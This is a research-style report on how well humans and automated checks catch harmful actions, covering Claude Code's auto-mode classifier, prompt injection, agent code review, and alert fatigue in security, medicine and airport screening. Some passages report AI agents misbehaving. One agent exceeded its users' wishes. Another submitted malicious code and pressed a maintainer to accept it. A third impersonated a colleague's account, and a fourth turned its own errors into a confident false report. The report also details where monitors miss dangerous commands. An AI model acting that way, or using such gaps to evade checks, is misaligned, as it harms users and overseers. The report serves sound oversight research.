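Anthropic did not publish how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands in this experiment, so the 89% catch rate is hard to judge.

Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false alarm rate from different data. The check has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' own sessions, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

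Those 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they include actions that people caught. The software missed about nine of the 52. Anthropic writes that auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.4% produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the check catches 89% of dangerous commands and blocks 0.4% of safe ones. For every 10,000 commands, it would block about 40 safe ones and an average of 0.9 dangerous ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be right. People would soon stop believing such an alarm. But the block goes to the agent instead of the user, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job, so a wrong block leads to little more than a retry and doesn't take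 up anyone's attention.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as the experiment's result, but users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm.

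The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worried most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic had cited an outside evaluation in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

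That caution is reasonable, because attacks in the same evaluation succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the permission checks switched off. This left very little for auto mode to catch, so the evaluation mostly measured how well the models resisted attacks by themselves.

### Single commands, standing permissions and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, and its experiment somewhat supports that view. The percentage alone doesn't support it, because nearly all commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

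Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single commands. They may well read plans more closely, though the rejection rates alone may not justify having people review plans instead of commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information, while most approval prompts show a raw command on one line.

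But rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a failure. They may reject a safe plan because it is too ambitious, uses the wrong tool or reminds them of something they forgot to ask for. If 39% of plans are unsuitable for reasons like these, excellent reviewers could reject 39% of plans without ever seeing a dangerous one. Plans also leave out details, so someone can approve a sensible plan to tidy a project and never see the later command that deletes the wrong folder. To compare the two kinds of review, researchers would have to plant the same failures in both and count how many of those failures people caught in each.

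Many users avoid approval prompts by giving standing permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. About 43% of users had allowed a program such as Python, which can run almost any instructions it receives, and another 5% had allowed every command. Someone who allows Python in order to run a familiar script has also allowed any script the agent writes later. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

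*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both. These reports can't show how often letting agents act without asking leads to damage, because people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong.

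Users who approve fewer of an agent's actions can still watch it just as closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more actions run automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. To interrupt, users have to notice a problem without being prompted, and the number of interruptions can't show how many problems they missed.

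### Showing people what they are approving

Some requests look harmless because the approval prompt omits what makes them harmful. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send that auditor a file with an ordinary name, but the file contains the full invoice records. A user who read the whole prompt carefully could still approve the request.

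The researchers tested four versions of the prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged six harmful requests and six harmless ones.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
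| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People with the fullest prompts refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, so their threshold for refusing fell, but their sensitivity also improved. If each refusal counts as a stop, d′ rises from about 1.3 with the short description to about 1.8 with the consequences. Unlike Chrome's redesigned warning, these prompts gave people facts that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

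Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, from the log to the consequences, lowered approvals of harmful requests by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The analysis was exploratory. Half of all requests were harmful, so volunteers had reason to be suspicious. This may partly explain why even those with the short description refused 45% of harmful requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers.

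A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In the first, one person believed an incorrect log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket, when it had added only two. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, people found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

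People notice much less when they aren't specifically asked to judge. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people ordinary office and technical tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. When the sole protection was a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them at a suspicious moment. These percentages are rough because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. The alert helped much more when people could easily check the result, as with a cover letter, than it did with a complicated travel booking.

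### Checking code that passes its tests

Programmers who let an agent work by itself usually see only the finished code. Automated tests catch some defects, but nothing alerts the programmers to the ones the tests miss.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the tests fail, and in two it had a defect that the tests missed. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it.

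Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed the defect, they did some checking beyond the required tests. But in 23 cases they only did general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

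One task asked for code to total a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. To think of that test, participants had to ask what could go wrong with this particular code. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

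A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The 9% figure comes from six people, and two more catches would have tripled it. The tasks also differed in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Across all tasks, people resolved about four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round.

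Results also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had learned how their earlier solutions had done. One participant said this feedback made them suspect a trap. Most reviewers at work never get such feedback. The agent's first attempt was also wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, far more often than a good agent's would be. If people miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, as they do in visual search, 39% is probably too high an estimate for everyday work with a reliable agent.

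### Failures that people found and tests missed

People do catch problems that automated tests miss, particularly when review is their main task. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source software, who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written code changes that had passed automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

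Some of those changes only had poor style, but others failed to fix the problem or broke something else. The maintainers also rejected 32% of the human-written changes, all of which the projects had actually accepted. Their rejections therefore include false alarms and matters of taste, so the figure of half doesn't measure how many faulty changes they caught. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The human-written changes averaged only about 17 lines, and few people could read a night's output from a modern agent as closely as the maintainers could read those.

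Reading a system's output can reveal failures that reading its code would not. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documented 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant built from AI agents. Its 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of them. A person found about 70% of the failures through normal use, for instance by noticing that a daily summary seemed shallow or had not arrived. In one case, the system had turned its own error messages into a confident report about a crisis at another company.

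Wu deliberately collected failures that had escaped the automated checks, so the 70% does not show that people outperform tests in general. The figure also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet. People often noticed the failures late, since the failures had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to automate this kind of reading. The rules caught all six test cases based on known failures but none of the four new kinds. Of 24 past failures, 16 had left no trace in the text that the program read. Software could take over the search for familiar mistakes, but Wu kept a weekly half-hour in which a person used the product and looked for anything odd.

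Human review also stopped an attack by an AI agent in July 2026. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent in a cybersecurity test submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and pressed its maintainer to accept it. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off some of its safeguards. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

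That maintainer was judging code from a stranger, which invites more suspicion than a request from an assistant the user chose and has already approved 50 times that day. We also can't work out a catch rate from one refusal, because nobody knows how many other maintainers would have accepted the same code.

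## Whether training and expertise help

The maintainer who refused the malicious code was used to judging other people's code. Browser users are amateurs by comparison, so trained reviewers might do much better.

Studies of IT professionals, security analysts, doctors and radiologists suggest that expertise helps, mostly when a case contains something an expert can recognise. But experts dismiss nearly all alarms of some kinds, and they seem to miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare.

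### IT professionals judging certificate errors

The closest comparison with browser users comes from Ukrop and colleagues, who set up a booth at a Czech software conference in 2018. They asked 75 attendees to imagine adding a registration system to the conference's website. A small program connected to five outside services, such as Microsoft and Google, and reported any certificate error. Participants could inspect each certificate and search the web for as long as they liked. They then rated their trust in each connection from 0 (outright untrustworthy) to 6 (good enough for their own bank).

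| Certificate | Average trust |
|---|---|
| No fault | 5.51 |
| Expired a week earlier | 2.43 |
| Signed by an authority that lacked permission for that name | 2.05 |
| Self-signed | 1.92 |
| Wrong name ("facesbook" instead of "facebook") | 0.68 |

The IT professionals spent about two minutes on most of the certificates, and 80% opened at least one to examine its contents. In contrast, nearly half of the Chrome users who clicked through a warning in 2013 did so within 1.5 seconds. But the researchers had asked the IT professionals to investigate, so the difference may be due as much to the assignment as to their expertise.

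Participants were most suspicious of the certificate with the misspelt name, an error that anyone who looked could see. Ukrop and colleagues think participants trusted two of the other certificates too much. Anyone can make a self-signed certificate, so it has never proved who runs a site, yet participants trusted it about as much as one that had expired the week before.

The other case was a certificate for accounts.google.com. The authority that signed it had permission to sign only for names ending in api.google.com, so someone might have been misusing the authority, which is far more serious than a late renewal. Participants spent an average of 4.9 minutes on this case, but only 25 of the 67 whose interviews the researchers analysed mentioned the restriction, and 19 gave a wrong explanation.

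Years in IT, formal education and self-rated knowledge did not predict how much people trusted any of the certificates. This fits the browser data, in which users who were probably skilled often dismissed more warnings. However, participants rated their knowledge of certificates as only "fair" on average, so the results apply more to people with general IT experience than to specialists.

Better wording made some difference. The researchers showed 31 participants rewritten error messages with a link to a page about the risks and what to do next. These participants' average trust in the self-signed certificate was 1.35, compared with 2.32 for those who saw the standard message (p = 0.006). Trust in the faultless certificate did not change significantly, so the new messages did not make people suspicious of everything. But the study included no self-signed certificate known to be harmless,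 so it can't show whether people got better at telling attacks from innocent errors.

### Security analysts and alarms that are technically correct

Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks, judge alarms all day. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21. The title comes from one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false. Other interviewees explained that most of these alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects what it was built to detect but the cause is innocent. They distinguished these from false alarms, in which a tool reports something that never happened. One customer sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use.

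Yang and colleagues measured how common this is at the supercomputing centre discussed earlier. At least 49% of its network alerts were benign triggers and 27% were failed attacks, and the researchers could not explain most of the rest. According to their slides, the centre received about 25,000 alerts a day after it began to block some attackers automatically, and software dealt with 45% of them. That left more than 13,000 a day for a team of nine. If they had divided these equally and done nothing else for eight hours, each would have had about 20 seconds per alert.

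In one attack, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, and only one of 24,921 alerts was related to it. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not have been detected from network alerts, however skilled the person judging them.

Much of what analysts need to know is about the organisation they protect. Alahmadi and colleagues describe an analyst who investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had just bought that company. Another had learned that an office in Dubai might be silent on a Friday. General security training can't teach these facts, and the alarms seldom include them. Analysts at one centre spent time investigating a flood of strange traffic from a new security tool, which the networking team sitting next to them didn't recognise either.

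Experts can also be right without being able to explain why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from that centre. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. However, an accuracy figure can overstate a reviewer's skill if most of the alarms are harmless.

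Two analysts with the same skill may also have different thresholds for reporting an alert because of how their employers treat them. Some analysts who monitor customers' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on almost anything suspicious because they fear looking incompetent or incurring a fine. Other centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissal.

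### Why doctors override drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions between drugs and unusual doses. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of such alerts. These high rates do not necessarily show carelessness. Where researchers checked the overrides against patients' records and medical guidelines, they judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. The range is wide partly because the studies covered different kinds of alert.

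Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, show why an override is often reasonable. At an Alabama hospital in 2023, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts. Fewer than 10% of the alerts were about the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were about related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it since the hospital recorded the allergy.

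Doctors sometimes override alerts out of caution. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients, doctors' most common reason for an override was wanting to repeat the measurement.

Still, the Alabama prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Doctors there told the researchers they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason to get past it, so the reasons they record are weak evidence of careful thought. Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides carried six times the risk of harm from a drug.

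To find out whether doctors dismiss the right alerts, researchers have to judge both the alert and the response. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, did this for 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital:

| | Doctor followed it | Doctor overrode it | Unclear whether the response was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant alert** | 13 | 15 | 0 |
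| **Irrelevant alert** | 8 | 340 | 6 |

The researchers judged 353 of the 382 responses (92.4%) appropriate, but a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately about 354 times.

The doctors could tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones fairly well. They followed 46% of the relevant alerts and only about 2% of the irrelevant ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 if we leave out the six unclear cases. But their threshold for following an alert was strict, as the formula for rare failures predicts, so they overrode more than half of the relevant ones.

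With only 28 relevant alerts, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%. The sample covered only drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and the judges agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant.

### Repeated alerts

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*). Over three and a half years, their software showed them 326,203 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

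Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were about 30% less likely to accept each reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. The number of patients clinicians saw made no clear difference, so the number of reminders seems to matter more than how busy someone is. However, the study was observational, and clinicians who get more reminders may also have sicker patients.

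About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, much as Chrome in 2013 repeated warnings that users had already responded to. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of the repeats.

Ancker and colleagues also looked for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by then. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. The researchers cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

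Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and doctors 0.2%. Doctors have more training in pharmacology, which may make them more willing to trust their own judgement. But the researchers did not check which overrides were right, so we can't tell whether the extra training made doctors better at judging alerts or just more confident.

### Radiologists looking for rare cancers

Only about three in every 1,000 screening mammograms show cancer. Evans and colleagues tested whether this rarity makes radiologists miss more cancers. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, which raised the share of mammograms with cancer to only about 1%. One of 14 radiologists read each added mammogram, and none reported noticing that a case didn't belong. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where half of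 the cases had cancer.

| | Normal work | Test session |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

Of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the test session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. So the signs were visible, and these radiologists had the skill to see them.

Rarity may not be the whole explanation. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in normal work, when they believed they were examining real patients. But a false alarm in normal work sends a healthy woman for further tests, whereas a false alarm in the test session harmed nobody. By the threshold formula, this difference alone would lead to more catches and more false alarms in the session. The researchers could not raise the share of cancers to 50% in the clinic, because the radiologists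 would have noticed at once.

The best-known contrary result is from a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues. According to Evans and colleagues, the study found that prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well a reader separates cancers from healthy cases across all possible thresholds. But that area can stay the same while readers adopt a stricter threshold and miss more cancers. Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008 and found changes in readers' confidence that fit such a shift, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

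Neither shows that rarity is harmless in practice. Evans and colleagues knew of no other study that had tested readers on cases with known answers in ordinary low-prevalence work.

### What a second reader can add

In double reading, two radiologists examine the same mammogram. Suppose each misses 30% of cancers and flags 20% of healthy cases, as in the normal work above, and either can call the woman back. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cancers but flag 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of healthy cases. Sensitivity (d′) rises from about 1.4 to 1.7, and the rest of the gain in cancers caught comes from a lower threshold.

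The real gain is probably smaller, because two readers make some of the same errors. A cancer hidden in dense tissue is hard for both to see, and both expect nearly every case to be healthy. Searching in pairs did not raise the catch rate in the laboratory tests by Wolfe's group.

A meeting to settle disagreements can remove false alarms, but it can also overrule the radiologist who was right. According to *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer*, a radiologist had noticed some of the missed cancers, but a consensus meeting did not think them suspicious enough. *Why we still miss breast cancers* recommends second opinions and a structured search of each image. These suggestions are sensible, but the paper does not measure their effects.

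### Relevance, authority, time and feedback

Doctors accept far more alerts when they are relevant. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals had screened out many unimportant warnings about drug interactions, and doctors accepted 40% of those that remained. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, prescribers accepted 63% of warnings based on each patient's genes. The yearly figure stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, so acceptance need not fade with time.

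The hospitals and alerts were different, so the comparison with Ancker's clinicians is only suggestive. Accepting an alert is also not always the right decision. Among the Harvard doctors who overrode alerts most often, about a third of the overrides that researchers checked were inappropriate.

The argument for making security alarms more relevant is based mostly on what analysts say they need. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded from their interviews that alarms should be reliable and explainable, support the analyst's own reasoning, include context and adapt to each organisation. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) similarly favours more specific detection rules over software that sorts alerts afterwards. The interviews did not test whether such alarms would improve decisions, although Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval prompts suggests that context can help people tell harmful requests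 from harmless ones.

Recognising a failure does little good if the reviewer can't stop it. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks often have no authority to block anything and can only notify the customer. When attackers broke into the American retailer Target in 2013, its detection software raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to staff in Minneapolis, who didn't act on it. The software could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off.

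*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered only a reminder. The hospital assigned different kinds of error to each alert level, so the strength of the alert may not explain the whole difference.

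Time is probably necessary, but none of these studies tested its effect by giving some experts more time than others. The IT professionals' confusion over the Google certificate suggests that extra time does little to help people who don't know what to look for.

The effect of feedback is harder to predict. Radiologists can learn from a cancer they missed if someone reviews the earlier mammogram, and European guidelines recommend doing this regularly. But in the laboratory studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every case made the prevalence effect worse. Doctors get similar feedback many times a day when they override an alert and the patient does well, confirming that nothing was wrong.

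## Designing and testing a human review step

Whoever sets up a review step decides which cases people see, how long they have for each one and what happens while they decide. These choices can matter as much as the reviewers' skill, and an organisation can work out much of their effect before hiring anyone.

### How much work reaches the reviewers

Suppose a bank's software makes 100,000 decisions a day about customers' credit limits. Ten of them are harmful, for instance because the software has confused a customer with someone of the same name who stopped repaying a loan. A second program, the detector, checks every decision and flags suspicious ones for a person to approve or stop. It flags 90% of the harmful decisions and 1% of the harmless ones.

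The detector flags nine of the ten harmful decisions, along with about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. Reviewers receive about 1,009 cases a day, of which only 0.9% are harmful. At two minutes per case, that is about 34 hours of work, enough for four or five people. If the bank could cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and still flag the same nine harmful decisions, reviewers would receive about 109 cases a day, which one person could review in under four hours.

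If the reviewers recognise 80% of the nine, they stop 7.2 harmful decisions on an average day, and the other 2.8 of the ten take effect. If they recognise 14%, about the rate for the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they stop 1.3, and 8.7 take effect. The table shows how much review time the bank spends on each harmful decision it stops.

| Detector's false alarm rate | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 14% |
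|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.7 hours | 27 hours |
| 0.1% | 30 minutes | 2.9 hours |

A harmful decision gets through if either check misses it, so the weaker check limits how many are stopped. With reviewers who catch 14%, a perfect detector would stop only one more harmful decision a week. Raising the reviewers' catch rate to 80% would stop about six more a day.

The calculation also assumes that the bank employs enough reviewers. If one person has eight hours to review the 1,009 cases, they can spend 28 seconds on each, or spend two minutes on each of 240 and leave the rest. A reviewer who checks only 240 cases and catches 80% of the harmful decisions among them will stop fewer than two a day. If the software approves the other 769 cases when a deadline passes, the bank reviews less than a quarter of its flagged decisions, even if its policy requires a review of every one.

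The shortage can appear suddenly, because software can increase its output much faster than an employer can train reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that groups of AI agents can fail. If the bank's software made twice as many decisions and the staff stayed the same, the backlog would grow by about 1,009 cases a day.

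Cutting false alarms usually means catching fewer real problems, as happened when Anthropic added a second stage to its automated check. If the bank's detector caught only 80% of harmful decisions at the lower false alarm rate, reviewers who catch 80% of those it flags would stop 6.4 a day instead of 7.2. The bank would save 30 hours of work a day and could use some of that time to look for the failures the detector misses.

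### Other ways to use the same hours

Sending flagged cases to reviewers is one of several arrangements. The table compares them for the same bank, assuming a 1% false alarm rate and reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful decisions they see.

| Arrangement | Review time per day | Harmful decisions stopped per day | Failures left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 3,333 hours | 8 | Those that reviewers overlook |
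| Review flagged cases | 34 hours | 7.2 | Those that the detector or the reviewers miss |
| Review 1,000 cases at random | 33 hours | 0.08 | Nearly all single failures |
| Review 200 plans for ten minutes each | 33 hours | Depends on how many show in the plan | Mistakes in carrying out a sound plan |
| Block every flagged case automatically | None | 9 | Those that the detector misses |
| Delay decisions or make them reversible | Only for cases that someone reports | Depends on who notices | Those that nobody notices in time or that nobody can undo |

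To review every decision, the bank would need more than 400 people, who would stop 0.8 more harmful decisions a day. Even that estimate is optimistic. Only one case in 10,000 would be harmful, and at that base rate, by the earlier threshold formula, a reviewer of moderate sensitivity who aimed only for accuracy would catch almost nothing.

**Random samples.** A daily random sample of a thousand decisions includes a harmful one about once in ten days, so sampling is a poor way to stop rare failures, but it doesn't depend on the detector. Suppose a software update introduces an error in 1% of decisions and the detector doesn't recognise it. A random sample of 300 unflagged decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one example, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, though reviewers still have to recognise the error. Sampling can therefore reveal a common failure that nobody anticipated. The detector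 also misses one harmful decision a day, and the bank would wait months for a random sample to include one of those.

Reviewers can check whole plans. Suppose the software works in 200 batches, each with a written plan, such as lowering the credit limits of customers whose income has fallen. A reviewer who reads a plan can catch a mistake that would affect hundreds of customers. But the reviewer can't tell from a sensible plan that the software will later confuse two people with the same name.

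A study of failed AI agent runs gives some evidence of how many errors a reviewer could catch from a plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs and mark where each error began. Half of the errors began within the first 18% of the run, long before any visible symptom, which is a reason to review early. However, only 37 of the 95 began while the agents were setting the limits of the task or deciding what to do. Agents also make such decisions in the middle of a run, so a reviewer who saw only the opening plan could have caught at most some of the 37.

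In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed. A later check could have used that information, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether people would have noticed it. Most of the runs also came from question-answering tests, not from work like the bank's, and the researchers relied on one AI model to interpret each run.

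**Automatic blocking.** Blocking every flagged decision stops all nine harmful ones that the detector catches, but it also holds up 1,000 correct ones. By the earlier rule for weighing misses against wrong stops, blocking is better than letting everything through if a harmful decision does more than 111 times as much harm as a wrong block. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the figure falls to 11. But blocking stops only 1.8 more harmful decisions a day than reviewers who catch 80% of the nine, so it makes most sense where a wrong block does very little harm, such as when an AI agent can try another command. A wrong block does much more harm to a customer waiting for a higher limit to pay for a funeral.

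**Delay and reversal.** The bank could warn customers three days before lowering their limit. If the software has mistaken a customer for somebody else, the customer will know at once, whereas a reviewer might need several records to work it out. But some customers won't read the message, and nobody will complain if the software wrongly raises a fraudster's limit.

Making a decision reversible is also difficult. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague for information through a company's chat system. It changed its account name to the colleague's, sent the question to the wrong person and waited until the run ended. Restoring the agent's memory would not have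 changed the account name back. Similarly, the bank can restore a credit limit, but it can't undo an embarrassing refusal at a hotel desk or a missed rent payment.

These arrangements work better together because each covers some failures that the others miss. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes deciding how much to automate in software security based on an action's consequences, whether it can be reversed, how urgent it is, how easy it is to verify and whether an attacker may be trying to exploit it. For the bank, this would favour notice and a delay for most reductions, since they are rarely urgent, and a reviewer for flagged decisions with serious consequences. The bank could also check a small random sample for failures that the detector misses and customers don't report.

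### Planted failures at airports

All the figures for the bank depend on knowing the reviewers' catch rate. The bank can learn this rate by mixing planted failures, which are harmless test cases known to be bad, into the real work. It can't learn the rate by waiting, because it hears about a missed failure only if somebody discovers the harm later.

Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals whether it was a test. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without the added item. If it wasn't, the bag goes for a manual search or an explosives check.

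Projection lets an airport measure each screener's catch rate, and EU rules require extra training for anyone who falls below a set level. It also makes threats less rare. Screeners who would otherwise almost never see a bomb regularly see images of one and learn whether they responded correctly. This should lower their threshold for flagging a bag, but it can't remove the prevalence effect, because few bags show a threat even with the planted images.

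The largest published test of the method is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025). They analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people hired by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

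Screeners whose catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Planted failures therefore measure real differences between reviewers. An earlier, far smaller study found this link in one dataset but not in another. The larger study covers only one airport, however, and the X-ray machines there had no automatic detection of explosives.

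It is less clear that projection makes screeners better at finding real threats. The catch rate for planted images rose over the four years, but there was no comparison group without projection. Training, experience, better recruitment or growing familiarity with the test images could explain the rise.

### When reviewers recognise the tests

The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed every item from four angles. It replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Each screener saw an average of 345 planted images per half-year, so a typical screener probably saw the same items several times over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from screeners remembering items.

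Some planted images also look artificial. The software may place a bomb at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, or make it appear to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners have said that they sometimes find a threat because it looks fake. If they came to rely on this, the test would measure how well they recognize planted images.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured how much this matters. They showed 83 professional screeners ordinary images mixed with 600 planted ones from a real airport. Other screeners had already rated how artificial each planted image looked. Items at an odd angle were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not, perhaps because people notice the overlap only after finding the item.

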